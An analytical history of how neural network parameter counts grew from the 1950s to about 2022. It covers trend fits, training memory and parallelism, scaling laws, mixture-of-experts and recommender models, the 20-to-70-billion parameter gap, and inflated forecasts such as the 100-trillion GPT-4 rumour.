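In their textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville extrapolated the growth in network size using a chart of 20 networks, from the perceptron of 1958 to GoogLeNet. They wrote that networks had "doubled in size roughly every 2.4 years" since the introduction of hidden units, the units between a network's input and output. At that rate, networks would not have as many neurons as the human brain "until at least the 2050s", unless new technologies allowed faster scaling. They added that biological neurons may compute more complicated functions than artificial ones, in which case the real gap is wider.

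Size here means the number of neurons, so the line is not a forecast of parameter counts. GoogLeNet, for example, has more neurons than AlexNet but only about a ninth as many parameters. Its first layer alone produces 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816 outputs, each of which counts as a neuron, while the whole of AlexNet has 650,000 neurons, according to its paper. A parameter is more like a synapse, a connection between two neurons, than like a neuron. Le and colleagues estimated that the human visual cortex was a million times larger than their billion-parameter network in neurons and synapses.

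A doubling time of 2.4 years corresponds to 0.125 OOMs per year, almost exactly the slope of the line through the four image networks and the big transformer. The match is a coincidence, since the textbook's line covers nearly six decades and tracks a different quantity, and the 95% interval for the five-model slope runs from −0.43 to 0.68.

### No visible break in 2012

Epoch AI found no break in parameter counts around 2012 in any field covered by its 2021 dataset of 139 systems, which suggests that AlexNet's victory did not come from a sudden jump in scale. Judging by eye, its researchers estimated that parameter counts doubled every 18 to 24 months from 2000 until sometime between 2016 and 2018, or grew by 0.15 to 0.20 orders of magnitude per year. Villalobos and colleagues later fitted a single trend line from 1952 to 2018, with no break at the start of the deep learning boom.

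Epoch AI's researchers described their support for this finding as weak, and only a large break would have been visible in their sample. Only 114 of the 139 systems date from 2000 or later, and dividing them by field leaves few on either side of 2012. Suppose a field had ten systems just before that year and ten just after, scattered as widely as the twelve models in the worked example. Chance alone could make the two groups differ by up to about a factor of 5, so a smaller jump would not stand out. AlexNet was about six times as large as the 10-million-parameter networks that Le and colleagues used for comparison, a difference close to that limit. A change in the growth rate would be even harder to detect.

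Evidence other than the fit also counts against a break in 2012. AlexNet set no size record, since the Google network had 17 times as many parameters, and the leading image networks that followed AlexNet in the contest showed no sustained growth.

Epoch AI's researchers also concluded that deep learning succeeded because a steady trend had finally taken it past rival methods, not because of an algorithmic improvement. Parameter counts can't establish this, because an algorithm can improve without changing the count. Residual connections, for example, improved the 34-layer network without adding parameters. Training compute did accelerate around 2010 in Sevilla and colleagues' data, so researchers were using much more computation per parameter well before they began adding parameters quickly.

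## 2018 to 2020: language models from 117 million to 175 billion parameters

Rapid growth in parameter counts began with language models. In June 2018 OpenAI published GPT-1, a transformer with 117 million parameters, about twice as many as AlexNet. Twenty-three months later the company published GPT-3, which had 1,500 times as many parameters as GPT-1.

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters | Multiple of the model before |
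|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | Jun 2018 | 117 million | |
| BERT-Large | Google | Oct 2018 | 340 million | 2.9 |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | Feb 2019 | 1.5 billion | 4.4 |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | Sep 2019 | 8.3 billion | 5.5 |
| T5-11B | Google | Oct 2019 | 11 billion | 1.3 |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | Feb 2020 | 17 billion | 1.5 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 10.3 |

Parameter counts grew in uneven steps, and the last step, to GPT-3, accounts for about a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale. A trend line fitted to the first six models has a doubling time of 2.7 months and gives about 56 billion parameters for May 2020. GPT-3 was about three times that size.

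In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described GPT-3 as ten times larger than any earlier "non-sparse" language model. It was only 28% larger than a sparse model from 2017, a mixture-of-experts model with 137 billion parameters. Villalobos and colleagues counted about four tenfold jumps among language models in their data, of which only Word2Vec's and GPT-3's came after 2010. Their count must also leave out the 2017 model.

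OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) but held back the trained model for fear of misuse. It released the full version only in November 2019, according to *GPT 2*, an archived Wikipedia article. Using the November date would lower the slope of the seven-model line from 1.51 to 1.43 OOMs per year. T5-11B, from *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), has both an encoder and a decoder, which together use about twice as many parameters as an encoder alone. Its larger parameter count is therefore weak evidence that it did more computation per token than Megatron-LM.

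OpenAI's models grew mainly by becoming wider. GPT-2 has 48 layers and a width of 1,600, while GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. By the 12 × layers × width² formula, the extra layers double the parameter count and the extra width multiplies it by 59. The combined factor of 118 is close to the ratio between the models' published sizes.

### Unlabelled text and parallel training

Image networks had depended on labelled pictures, which were scarce. Language models can learn from ordinary text, because their predictions can be checked against the next token in the passage. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained GPT-1 on unlabelled text, then adapted it to particular tasks with labelled examples. In 2020, Brown and colleagues reported that the web archive Common Crawl contained nearly a trillion words, enough to train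 their largest models without using any passage twice.

The transformer made it practical to train on so much text. A recurrent network reads one token at a time, and each step depends on the one before, so a passage of 1,024 tokens takes 1,024 consecutive steps. A transformer can process every position in a training passage at once, as long as it blocks earlier positions from using later tokens. GPT-2 only has to compute its 48 layers in sequence, whatever the length of the passage. Most of the work in each layer is large matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) do efficiently.

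### Fitting a model into memory

The simplest way to train on many GPUs is data parallelism. Each GPU holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different share of the text, and the GPUs average their results before each update. Adding GPUs speeds up training but doesn't make room for a larger model, since every copy has to fit on one GPU.

In *ZeRO* (2019), Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues calculated how much memory it takes to train GPT-2. Its 1.5 billion weights occupy only 3 GB at 2 bytes each, but training also needs a gradient for each weight, which measures how changing that weight would affect the error. The usual optimizer, Adam, uses the gradients to update the weights and keeps two running averages for each weight, the momentum and the variance. It stores these at 4 bytes each, along with a more precise copy of the weights.

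| Stored during training | Bytes per parameter | GPT-2, full copy on each GPU | GPT-2, optimizer state split over 64 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 3 GB | 3 GB |
| Gradients | 2 | 3 GB | 3 GB |
| Precise copy of weights | 4 | 6 GB | 0.09 GB |
| Momentum | 4 | 6 GB | 0.09 GB |
| Variance | 4 | 6 GB | 0.09 GB |
| Total | 16 | 24 GB | 6.3 GB |

Training therefore takes eight times as much memory as the weights alone, and the 24 GB doesn't include activations, the intermediate results used to calculate gradients. For a batch of 32 passages of about 1,000 tokens, these take another 60 GB. Recomputing most activations instead of storing them reduces this to about 8 GB but requires a third more computation. The total is then 32 GB, all the memory of the Nvidia V100 GPUs that these groups used, leaving none for temporary storage. Rajbhandari and colleagues put the practical limit for data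 parallelism on such GPUs at 1.4 billion parameters, just below the size of GPT-2.

Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, passed this limit with model parallelism, dividing each layer among several GPUs. The difficult part is avoiding constant communication between them. In a feed-forward block, one matrix produces a set of intermediate values, a nonlinear function changes each value separately, and a second matrix combines them. Each GPU holds some columns of the first matrix and the matching rows of the second, so it can compute its share of the intermediate values, apply the nonlinear function and multiply by its rows without data from the others. The GPUs then add up their results. If the first matrix were divided by rows instead, each GPU would have only part of every intermediate value, and the GPUs would have to exchange these parts before the nonlinear step.

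The attention block is easier to divide because its units, called heads, already work independently. With both blocks divided this way, each layer needs only two exchanges between GPUs in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Shoeybi and colleagues split each copy of their 8.3-billion-parameter model over 8 GPUs and ran 64 copies, using 512 GPUs. At 16 bytes per parameter, each GPU held about 17 GB of weights, gradients and optimizer state. The system ran at about three quarters of the speed that perfect scaling from a single GPU would have given.

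The method worked well only while each copy of the model stayed inside one server. GPUs in the same server could exchange 300 GB per second, compared with 100 GB per second between servers. When Rajbhandari and colleagues used the Megatron-LM software to spread a 40-billion-parameter model over two servers, the GPUs ran at less than 5% of their peak speed.

Their alternative, ZeRO, keeps data parallelism but removes the duplication. Each GPU stores the optimizer state for only its own share of the parameters, which cuts the total per GPU by nearly three quarters (last column of the table). Splitting the gradients as well reduces GPT-2's requirement to 3.3 GB per GPU, and splitting the weights too reduces it to 0.4 GB. The last step increases communication by half, because the GPUs must send each other weights as they need them.

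Shoeybi and colleagues wrote that Microsoft trained Turing-NLG with Megatron, while Rajbhandari and colleagues credited ZeRO. ZeRO can be used together with model parallelism, which probably explains both claims.

By the same arithmetic, GPT-3 needs 2.8 terabytes, enough to fill 88 GPUs with 32 GB each, before counting activations. OpenAI trained it on V100s, splitting both individual matrices and the sequence of layers across them. By then, memory was no longer an absolute limit. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that a trillion-parameter model would fit on 1,024 GPUs with 16 GB each, but that training it on them could take more than a year.

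### Why developers wanted larger models

At first, the evidence for making models larger came from test scores. On LAMBADA, a common test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage, Shoeybi and colleagues' models scored 45% with 355 million parameters, 62% with 2.5 billion and 67% with 8.3 billion. In earlier experiments, however, BERT models larger than BERT-Large had performed worse than it did. Shoeybi and colleagues traced this to the order of operations inside each layer. After they rearranged the operations, performance improved steadily with size up to 3.9 billion parameters.

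Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, turned this impression into a formula. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss on text it had not seen. The loss is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. When data and training time were plentiful, it followed a power law in the number of parameters, N:

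loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and multiplying them by ten lowers it by 16%. These gains are small, but they continued throughout the range tested.

A developer with a fixed amount of compute, C, has to choose between a larger model and longer training. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size and the number of training tokens, D, grow as

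N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

With ten times as much compute, a developer should therefore make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent account of the law, points out an apparent contradiction. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for data is 0.095, larger than the 0.076 for parameters, so adding data seems to lower the loss faster. But the data exponent describes models limited by the size of their dataset. The choice under a fixed budget depends on another of their equations, which adds a penalty for stopping training early to the loss from limited size:

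loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

where S is the number of training steps. The second term falls much faster than the first, so a few more steps are enough to keep the two in balance, and most of the extra compute can go to parameters. Minimising this loss for a given amount of compute gives an exponent of 0.71, close to the measured 0.73.

The equation also implies that developers were training their models for too long, since they usually continued until the loss had nearly stopped falling. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model 2.7 times as large, stopped earlier, could reach the same loss with 65% less compute.

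Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling law in January 2020, too late to have influenced the models up to T5-11B, but OpenAI used it to plan GPT-3. Brown and colleagues wrote that, because of the law, they trained much larger models on many fewer tokens than was typical. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Its training took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations, estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens. For that much compute, Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives an optimal size of roughly 300 to 500 billion parameters, depending on the adjustment for batch size, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

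This was a long extrapolation from models of at most 1.5 billion parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain the law and warned that they might have failed to tune an important training setting. They also showed that the law had to break down eventually, because the loss it predicts would fall below what the slowly growing amount of data allows. They estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and considered that point many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3, released four months later with 175 billion parameters, was within a factor of six of their central estimate.

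The loss continued to follow the trend over a further hundredfold increase in compute, with at most a slight deviation. This supports the claim that larger models trained with more compute improve predictably. It doesn't show that Kaplan and colleagues divided the compute correctly between parameters and data, because Brown and colleagues trained all eight of their main models on the same 300 billion tokens. In 2022 researchers revised the division strongly in favour of data.

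Turing-NLG had twice as many parameters as Megatron-LM but scored only 1.5 percentage points higher on LAMBADA, and some critics concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then scored 76% without worked examples in its input and 86% with a few. The score without examples was 8 points above Turing-NLG's, or about 2.4 points per doubling in size, so the gain per doubling had not continued to shrink. The comparison is imperfect because the models had different training data. GPT-3's also included a significant minority of the test passages, although Brown and colleagues found that this had a negligible effect.

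### The first doubling times

Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón made the first estimates of this growth from a large dataset in their June 2021 article for Epoch AI. They found that the parameter counts of language models had been doubling every 18 to 24 months, then began doubling much faster. One passage gives the new doubling time as 3 to 5 months, estimated by eye, while the summary and another passage give 4 to 8 months. The article doesn't explain why they differ.

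| Doubling time | Slope (OOMs per year) | Growth over 23 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.20 | 200 times |
| 4 months | 0.90 | 54 times |
| 5 months | 0.72 | 24 times |
| 8 months | 0.45 | 7 times |

The two ranges of doubling times overlap at 4 to 5 months. The later fit by Villalobos and colleagues, at 0.9 orders of magnitude per year, is at the fast end of the overlap. But in 2021, the extremes of the ranges implied growth by a factor of either 7 or 200 in less than two years.

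None of these rates matches the 1,500-fold increase from GPT-1 to GPT-3, which is a doubling every 2.2 months. The seven landmarks begin with a model that was small even for its time and end with an exceptionally large one. A wider sample also includes language models that became notable for reasons other than size, which lower the slope.

In the article's summary, Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón stated that returns to scale "must have increased" around 2016 to 2018. That is too strong, and elsewhere in the article they left the cause open. They suggested that developers might simply have recognised the advantages of larger models, or that new architectures such as the transformer might have scaled better. A chart of parameter counts cannot separate these causes, and the timing fits both. The transformer appeared in 2017, and the software for splitting models spread over the next two years,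 as large companies began spending more on language models.

They also suggested possible reasons why vision models had not grown as quickly. One was a shortage of training data, which is consistent with the overfitting that He and colleagues saw in their 1,202-layer network. Another was that vision models need more computation per parameter, which is true of convolutional layers.

### Model size against chip memory

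Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) fitted a much steeper line in *AI and Memory Wall*. In their regression, which excludes recommendation systems, large transformers grew 410-fold every two years between 2018 and 2022. That is 1.31 OOMs per year, or a doubling time of 2.8 months. Every two years, the memory of a single GPU only doubled, so the ratio of model size to GPU memory grew about 205-fold.

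The 410-fold rate cannot hold for all four years, because starting from GPT-1 it would give about 20 trillion parameters by mid-2022, ten times as many as the largest model in Villalobos and colleagues' data for the period. It is closer to the pace of 2018 to 2020, and it probably differs from Villalobos and colleagues' slope of 0.9 because it was fitted to a narrower selection of models.

The comparison with memory is sounder, because even a slope of 0.9 is six times that of GPU memory. To plot parameter counts and memory on one chart, Gholami and colleagues divided each GPU's memory by 6 to approximate the largest model it could train. For a 32 GB GPU, this gives about 5.3 billion parameters, nearly four times the practical limit that Rajbhandari and colleagues reported. But a different constant divisor would only move the memory line up or down, not change its slope, so the gap would widen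 at the same rate.

Splitting a model over more GPUs closes the gap in capacity but makes training depend more on the connections between them. Gholami and colleagues found that over 20 years, the peak computing speed of server hardware rose 60,000-fold, while memory bandwidth rose 100-fold and the rate of transfer between chips only 30-fold. The review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) still identifies memory, including the speed of moving data and the energy this takes, as the main constraint on hardware for language models.

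## 2021 to early 2022: trillion-parameter models and the steepest fitted lines

In January 2021, eight months after GPT-3, Google published a language model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Other models passed a trillion over the following year. These models relied on components that stay mostly idle for any one input, namely experts in language models and embedding tables in recommendation systems. Dense language models grew far more slowly, and the largest had about three times as many parameters as GPT-3.

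| Model | Developer | Date | Type | Total parameters | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-C | Google | Jan 2021 | mixture of experts | 1.57 trillion | 9.0 |
| Model-F | Facebook | Apr 2021 | recommender | 12 trillion | 69 |
| WuDao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Jun 2021 | mixture of experts | 1.75 trillion | 10 |
| M6-10T | Alibaba | Oct 2021 | mixture of experts | 10 trillion | 57 |
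| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | Oct 2021 | dense | 530 billion | 3.0 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | Dec 2021 | dense | 280 billion | 1.6 |
| GLaM | Google | Dec 2021 | mixture of experts | 1.2 trillion | 6.9 |
| PaLM | Google | Apr 2022 | dense | 540 billion | 3.1 |

The sizes of WuDao 2.0 and M6-10T are the commonly reported ones.

### Adding experts

In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) set out to increase the parameter count while keeping the computation per example constant, hypothesizing that the extra parameters would still help. Their router sends each token to one expert per layer. Shazeer's 2017 design had used several, because he and his colleagues expected the router to learn only if it could compare at least two. The newer router learns with one because the layer multiplies the chosen expert's output by the probability the router gave it, which lets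 training adjust the router.

The dimensions of the largest version, Switch-C, show where its parameters are. Each expert consists of two matrices of 2,080 × 6,144, or 25.6 million weights in all. Each layer has 2,048 experts, and there are 15 layers in the encoder and 15 in the decoder:

30 × 2,048 × 25.6 million ≈ 1.57 trillion

This is almost the entire model. Each token passes through one expert in each of the 30 layers, which uses only 767 million expert weights, and the attention blocks add about the same number. Processing a token therefore uses at most about 1.5 billion parameters, a thousandth of the total. Doubling the number of experts would add another 1.57 trillion parameters but increase the computation by less than 10%, because only the router's share would grow.

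The real costs are memory and communication. Fedus and colleagues gave each processor core its own expert, so the model grew with the number of cores. Each expert accepts a limited number of tokens per batch, equal to its share under an even split plus a margin. If the router sends it too many, the surplus tokens skip the expert and continue unchanged to the next step. As in the 2017 design, training adds a penalty to keep the load even:

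penalty = 0.01 × N × Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives expert i. With perfectly even routing, the penalty is 0.01. If the router sent every token to the same expert with full confidence, the penalty would be N times as large. In practice, fewer than 1% of tokens typically had to skip an expert.

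Fedus and colleagues also trained a 395-billion-parameter version, Switch-XXL, which does as much computation as the dense T5-11B.

| Model | Parameters | Operations per sequence | Loss after 500,000 steps | SQuAD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 6.3 trillion | 1.095 | |
| Switch-XXL | 395 billion | 6.3 trillion | 1.008 | 89.6 |
| Switch-C | 1,571 billion | 0.89 trillion | 1.043 | 87.7 |

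Switch-C had a lower loss than T5-11B with a seventh of the computation per sequence, which supports the hypothesis that more parameters help by themselves. But although it had four times as many parameters as Switch-XXL, it had a higher loss and a lower score on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage. Fedus and colleagues wrote that the relationship between test performance, computation and parameter count was poorly understood.

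GLaM used a larger share of its parameters than Switch-C did. Du, Huang and colleagues (2021) report in *GLaM* that the model needed half as much computation as GPT-3 to generate text, which implies somewhat under 100 billion active parameters. It took a third of the energy to train and performed better overall than GPT-3 on 29 language tasks. GLaM and Switch-C both count as trillion-parameter models, but GLaM's active count is roughly 60 times as large.

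### Embedding tables with trillions of parameters

The largest model of the period recommended content on Facebook. *Software-Hardware Co-design for Fast and Scalable Training of Deep Learning Recommendation Models* (Mudigere, Hao and colleagues, 2021) described three systems that the company, now called Meta, was using. Each system takes categories such as users, posts and pages as inputs, and has a separate embedding table for each category. It looks up rows in these tables, combines them into a single row and passes the result to a small ordinary network.

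Model-F, the 12-trillion-parameter system, has a few huge tables with about 10 billion rows of 256 numbers each, or 2.56 trillion parameters per table. A lookup retrieves 20 rows on average, or 5,120 numbers. Another 10 billion rows would add 2.56 trillion parameters without adding any arithmetic to the lookup. Its ordinary neural network has seven layers with an average size of 490, so it has about 7 × 490² ≈ 1.7 million weights if the layers are roughly square.

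Model-F performs about 5 million operations per example, fewer than AlexNet's first convolutional layer. Another of the three systems, model-A, has 793 billion parameters and performs 638 million operations per example. Model-F has 15 times as many parameters but does less than 1% of the computation.

Storing the tables was the hard part. At 4 bytes for each parameter and 4 more for its optimizer state, 12 trillion parameters need 96 terabytes. Mudigere and colleagues cut this to 24 terabytes by storing each parameter in 2 bytes and keeping one optimizer value per table row instead of one per parameter. Sixteen servers with 128 GPUs in total could then train the model, with most of the tables in main memory.

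### Dense models at half a trillion

A dense model the size of Switch-C would need nine times GPT-3's training compute if trained on the same 300 billion tokens. *Scaling AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists PaLM (540 billion parameters) and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) as the largest publicly known dense models. *Cerebras Slays GPUs, Breaks Record for Largest AI Models*, from Tom's Hardware, puts Gopher at 280 billion.

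PaLM appeared 23 months after GPT-3 and was 3.1 times as large, which is a doubling every 14 months. In the 23 months before GPT-3, OpenAI's models had grown 1,500-fold.

Sparse models had larger parameter totals, but models with up to hundreds of billions of parameters still dominated language leaderboards, according to *Trillions of Parameters*, a review from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The review attributed this partly to the difficulty of processing a trillion or more parameters.

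### The 2022 fits

Villalobos and colleagues fitted their trend lines in 2022, when the data already included very large models, both sparse and dense. Their paper and the shorter web version they published for Epoch AI give different doubling times.

| Models included | Number | Slope (OOMs per year) | Doubling time, paper | Doubling time, web version | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2018 | 109 | 0.1 | 39.1 months | 39.7 months | 0.62 |
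| 2018 to 2022, all | 129 | 0.9 | 4.2 months | 4.0 months | 0.31 |
| 2018 to 2022, below 20 billion | 102 | 0.5 | 8 months | 8.0 months | 0.25 |
| 2018 to 2022, above 70 billion | 27 | 0 (web: −0.1) | 209 months | −14.2 months | 0.00 |

The disagreement seems to come from how the results were reported rather than from different data. The paper by Villalobos and colleagues follows each doubling time with a low, a middle and a high value in brackets, and the web version uses the middle value as its estimate. For models above 70 billion parameters, the slope is so close to zero that neither 209 months nor −14.2 months is a meaningful doubling time.

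The web version by Villalobos and colleagues also mentions 237 models, although the groups in its table add up to 238, the paper's total. It gives growth since 2018 as four orders of magnitude, while the paper gives five. The web version's figure is closer to the fitted line, which rises by 3.6 orders of magnitude in four years, while the paper's is closer to the range the paper lists for the period, from 30 million to 2 trillion parameters.

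The 4-month doubling time is less certain than the paper's brackets of 3.5 to 4.3 months suggest. For any least-squares line through n points,

standard error of the slope / slope = √((1/R² − 1) / (n − 2))

With R² = 0.31 and 129 models, the standard error of the slope is 13% of the slope itself. This gives a 95% interval of about 0.66 to 1.14 orders of magnitude per year, or a doubling time of 3.2 to 5.4 months. The published ranges in brackets probably have a lower confidence level.

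Even at the slow end of that interval, parameters were doubling faster than training compute, which Sevilla and colleagues found to double about every 6 months over the deep learning era. Dense models could not have sustained both rates for long, because compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so the number of training tokens would have had to halve every year. The more likely explanation is a change in the mix of models. Villalobos and colleagues pointed to the growing share of language models, which have many parameters for the compute they use. Mixture-of-experts layers and embedding tables further raise the ratio of parameters to compute.

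### One trend or two groups

Villalobos and colleagues thought that two groups might describe the years after 2018 better than a single line. Models below 20 billion parameters would continue the earlier trend at a faster rate, doubling in size every 8 months. Models above 70 billion would form a separate group with no growth. Language models in the upper group appeared to shrink over time only because two early mixture-of-experts models, Switch and Google's GShard, were so large, and the trend was flat without them.

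They warned that this division risked overfitting, since it splits a small sample by both date and size. The division also lowers the slopes. Suppose that all models after 2018 were scattered around one line rising at 0.9 OOMs per year. Few of the early ones would exceed 20 billion parameters, but many of the later ones would. Removing everything above 20 billion would therefore remove mostly late models, and a line fitted to the rest would rise more slowly than 0.9 OOMs per year. A minimum of 70 billion flattens the upper group's line as well, just as Epoch AI's fixed compute threshold flattens a line through large-scale models.

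The slower growth below 20 billion parameters is therefore weak evidence that the models form two groups, and the scarcity of models between the groups is better evidence.

### The gap between 20 and 70 billion parameters

Derek Jones had noticed the scarcity of models in this range, and Villalobos and colleagues named it the parameter gap. To test whether chance could explain it, they simulated 238 models with the same dates as the real ones, scattered at random around a fitted line, and measured the widest empty range with at least ten models on each side. After 10,000 runs, they put the probability of a gap as wide as the real one at around 10⁻⁵. The probability was 0.02 for language models alone and 0.23 for the "Other" category, which includes speech recognition, drawing and systems that combine text with images.

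The figure of 10⁻⁵ deserves little weight. Ten thousand runs cannot directly measure a probability below 1 in 10,000, so the figure presumably comes from extrapolation. The simulation also used a single slope for seven decades, although the same paper found that the slope changed ninefold in 2018, and this unrealistic assumption might partly explain the low probability. The result for language models is more informative, because nearly all the models above the gap were language models. But it is based on 71 models, only 12 of them above the gap, and a probability of 1 in 50 is only suggestive.

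The range was not completely empty. Anthropic had a 52-billion-parameter model that didn't meet the dataset's criteria. Smaller versions of three larger models also fell in the range, HyperCLOVA at 39 billion, PaLM at 62 billion and FLAN, another Google model, at 68 billion, but the dataset included only the largest model from each paper. Villalobos and colleagues replied that this rule did not explain why hardly any paper had its largest model in the range.

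They considered several explanations:

- **Splitting the training across servers.** At 16 bytes per parameter, a 20-billion-parameter model needs 320 GB, which is all the memory of a server with eight 40 GB GPUs. Anything larger has to be split over several servers, which takes considerable engineering work. A team that has paid this fixed cost has little reason to stop at 30 billion. But the developers they contacted did not describe this threshold as a major factor in their decisions.
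- **Running the finished model on one GPU.** A single GPU could run a 20-billion-parameter model but not one of 40 billion. The research collective EleutherAI gave this as a reason for limiting its GPT-NeoX model to 20 billion. Splitting a finished model is easier than splitting its training, however, and other groups that wanted wide access still released models of about 175 billion.
- **Competition with GPT-3.** GPT-3 was ten times as large as earlier dense language models. A developer who wanted to beat it needed a similarly large model or a new idea, while others worked on more specialised problems with small models.
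- **Unequal access to computing.** Companies with large budgets might build the giants and everyone else the small models. But large companies also built many of the small models, and this explanation does not account for their avoiding the middle.
- **Special hardware.** Jones suggested that models above about 50 billion parameters called for purpose-built computers. Most of the large models had in fact used chips that anyone could rent.

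Villalobos and colleagues considered competition with GPT-3 the best-supported explanation for the gap, because most models above the gap had set records in generating English or Chinese text and most of those below it had not. The main objection is that the large version of Word2Vec had also been ten times the size of earlier language models, yet no gap followed it. They replied that GPT-3's jump in size raised training costs much more and came when developers had begun to plan around scaling laws.

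The gap was already closing when Villalobos and colleagues described it. It first ran from Turing-NLG's 17 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, an order of magnitude. FLAN's main version, with 137 billion, narrowed it to 0.91 orders of magnitude, DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion, to 0.61, and GPT-NeoX-20B to 0.54. Villalobos and colleagues expected the gap to disappear within a couple of years, and well-known models soon appeared inside it. The largest version of Meta's LLaMA, released in February 2023, had 65 billion parameters, and Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, followed in November. Both were the largest models in their releases, so the rule against smaller versions would not have excluded them.

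### Forecasts of 100 trillion parameters

The steepest extrapolations came from lines drawn through a few famous language models. In February 2021, the blog post *Moore's Law, but on Spice* estimated that parameter counts had grown roughly tenfold every three months from GPT-2 to Switch. It calculated that, at this pace, models would reach 1,600 trillion parameters by the end of 2021, but expressed doubt that the pace would last.

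The rate was too high even for the models in the post. The post dates GPT-2 to its full release in November 2019. From then to GPT-3, parameter counts indeed grew tenfold every 2.9 months, but from GPT-2 to Switch they did so only every 4.6 months. If GPT-2 is dated to its announcement in February 2019, the growth to Switch was tenfold every 7.6 months.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the best-known forecast in his keynote on 12 April 2021. According to Rev's *NVIDIA GTC 2021 Keynote Event with CEO Jensen Huang Transcript April 12* (2021), he said model sizes were doubling every two and a half months. He expected models with several trillion parameters by 2022 and more than 100 trillion by 2023. As a "very loose comparison", he said the human brain has about 125 trillion synapses.

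The rate probably came from a chart in the slides published by NVIDIA (2021). The chart has seven language models, from ELMo, with 94 million parameters, to GPT-3. ELMo appeared in February 2018, 27 months before GPT-3, and growth between the two equals a doubling every 2.5 months. A least-squares line through all seven models gives a doubling time of 2.6 months. Every model on the chart is dense, and the most recent was already 11 months old. Huang also compared GPT-3 with the smaller version of the 2017 transformer, which had 65 million parameters. That comparison gives a doubling time of 3.1 months.

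His forecast implied slower growth than his stated rate. Starting from GPT-3, doubling every 2.5 months would reach 100 trillion parameters in April 2022. Reaching that size at the start of 2023 requires doubling every 3.5 months, and reaching it at the end of 2023 requires doubling every 4.7 months.

Huang also said in the talk that a trillion-parameter model would take three to four months to train on Selene, Nvidia's own supercomputer and the fifth fastest in the world. At that rate, a dense model with 100 trillion parameters would take 25 to 33 years to train on the same amount of text, or a few months on about a hundred Selenes. Huang didn't say whether his forecast was for dense models, and a mixture-of-experts model could have reached 100 trillion parameters with far less computation. Alibaba's M6-10T, a mixture-of-experts model, met his expectation of several trillion parameters within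 six months. Nvidia had a commercial interest in the forecast, since it sold the hardware such models would need.

In October 2021, *Large Language Models*, an essay from Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models, described the growth in model size as "another Moore's Law". Under the original Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The essay had language models growing tenfold a year, which is more than six times as steep on a logarithmic scale. The essay criticized the race for size rather than forecasting its continuation, and warned of rising costs and diminishing returns. It responded to the release of Megatron-Turing NLG, which was well below the supposed trend. Tenfold annual growth from GPT-3 would have given 4.6 trillion parameters by that month, nearly nine times as many as the new model had.

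| Source | Rate | Slope (OOMs per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moore's Law, but on Spice* | tenfold every 3 months | 4.0 | 0.9 months |
| NVIDIA keynote | doubling every 2.5 months | 1.4 | 2.5 months |
| Hugging Face | tenfold a year | 1.0 | 3.6 months |
| Villalobos and colleagues | fit to 129 models | 0.9 | 4.2 months |

The essay also repeated a rumour that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters. The figure came from Andrew Feldman, the head of the chip company Cerebras, and was neither an extrapolation nor something OpenAI had announced. Will Knight quoted Feldman in the August 2021 *Wired* article *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*. Feldman attributed the figure to conversations with OpenAI and said the model would not be ready for several years. Cerebras was then promoting hardware for networks with 120 trillion parameters, a capacity it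 had tested only with synthetic parameters.

The Algorithmic Bridge's newsletter article *GPT-4* describes how the rumour spread. Its writer had turned Feldman's remark into a headline in September 2021, and the piece drew 100,000 views. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied the figure soon afterwards at an online meetup but asked participants not to share what he said, so the writer did not publish the denial until April 2022. After ChatGPT's release that November, images comparing GPT-3 with a 100-trillion-parameter GPT-4 spread much further than the original claim, and two of them drew 5 million views on Twitter.

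## 2022 to 2024: why leading models stopped growing and shrank

The dense models of 2021 had up to three times as many parameters as GPT-3, but their developers trained them on about the same amount of text, roughly 300 billion tokens. In March 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that this balance wasted computing power. Their model Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters of their earlier model Gopher and nearly five times its training text, and outperformed it on almost every test. The largest dense models stopped growing soon afterwards, and by the end of 2024 the leading commercial models were probably several times smaller than GPT-4.

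### Equal growth in parameters and tokens

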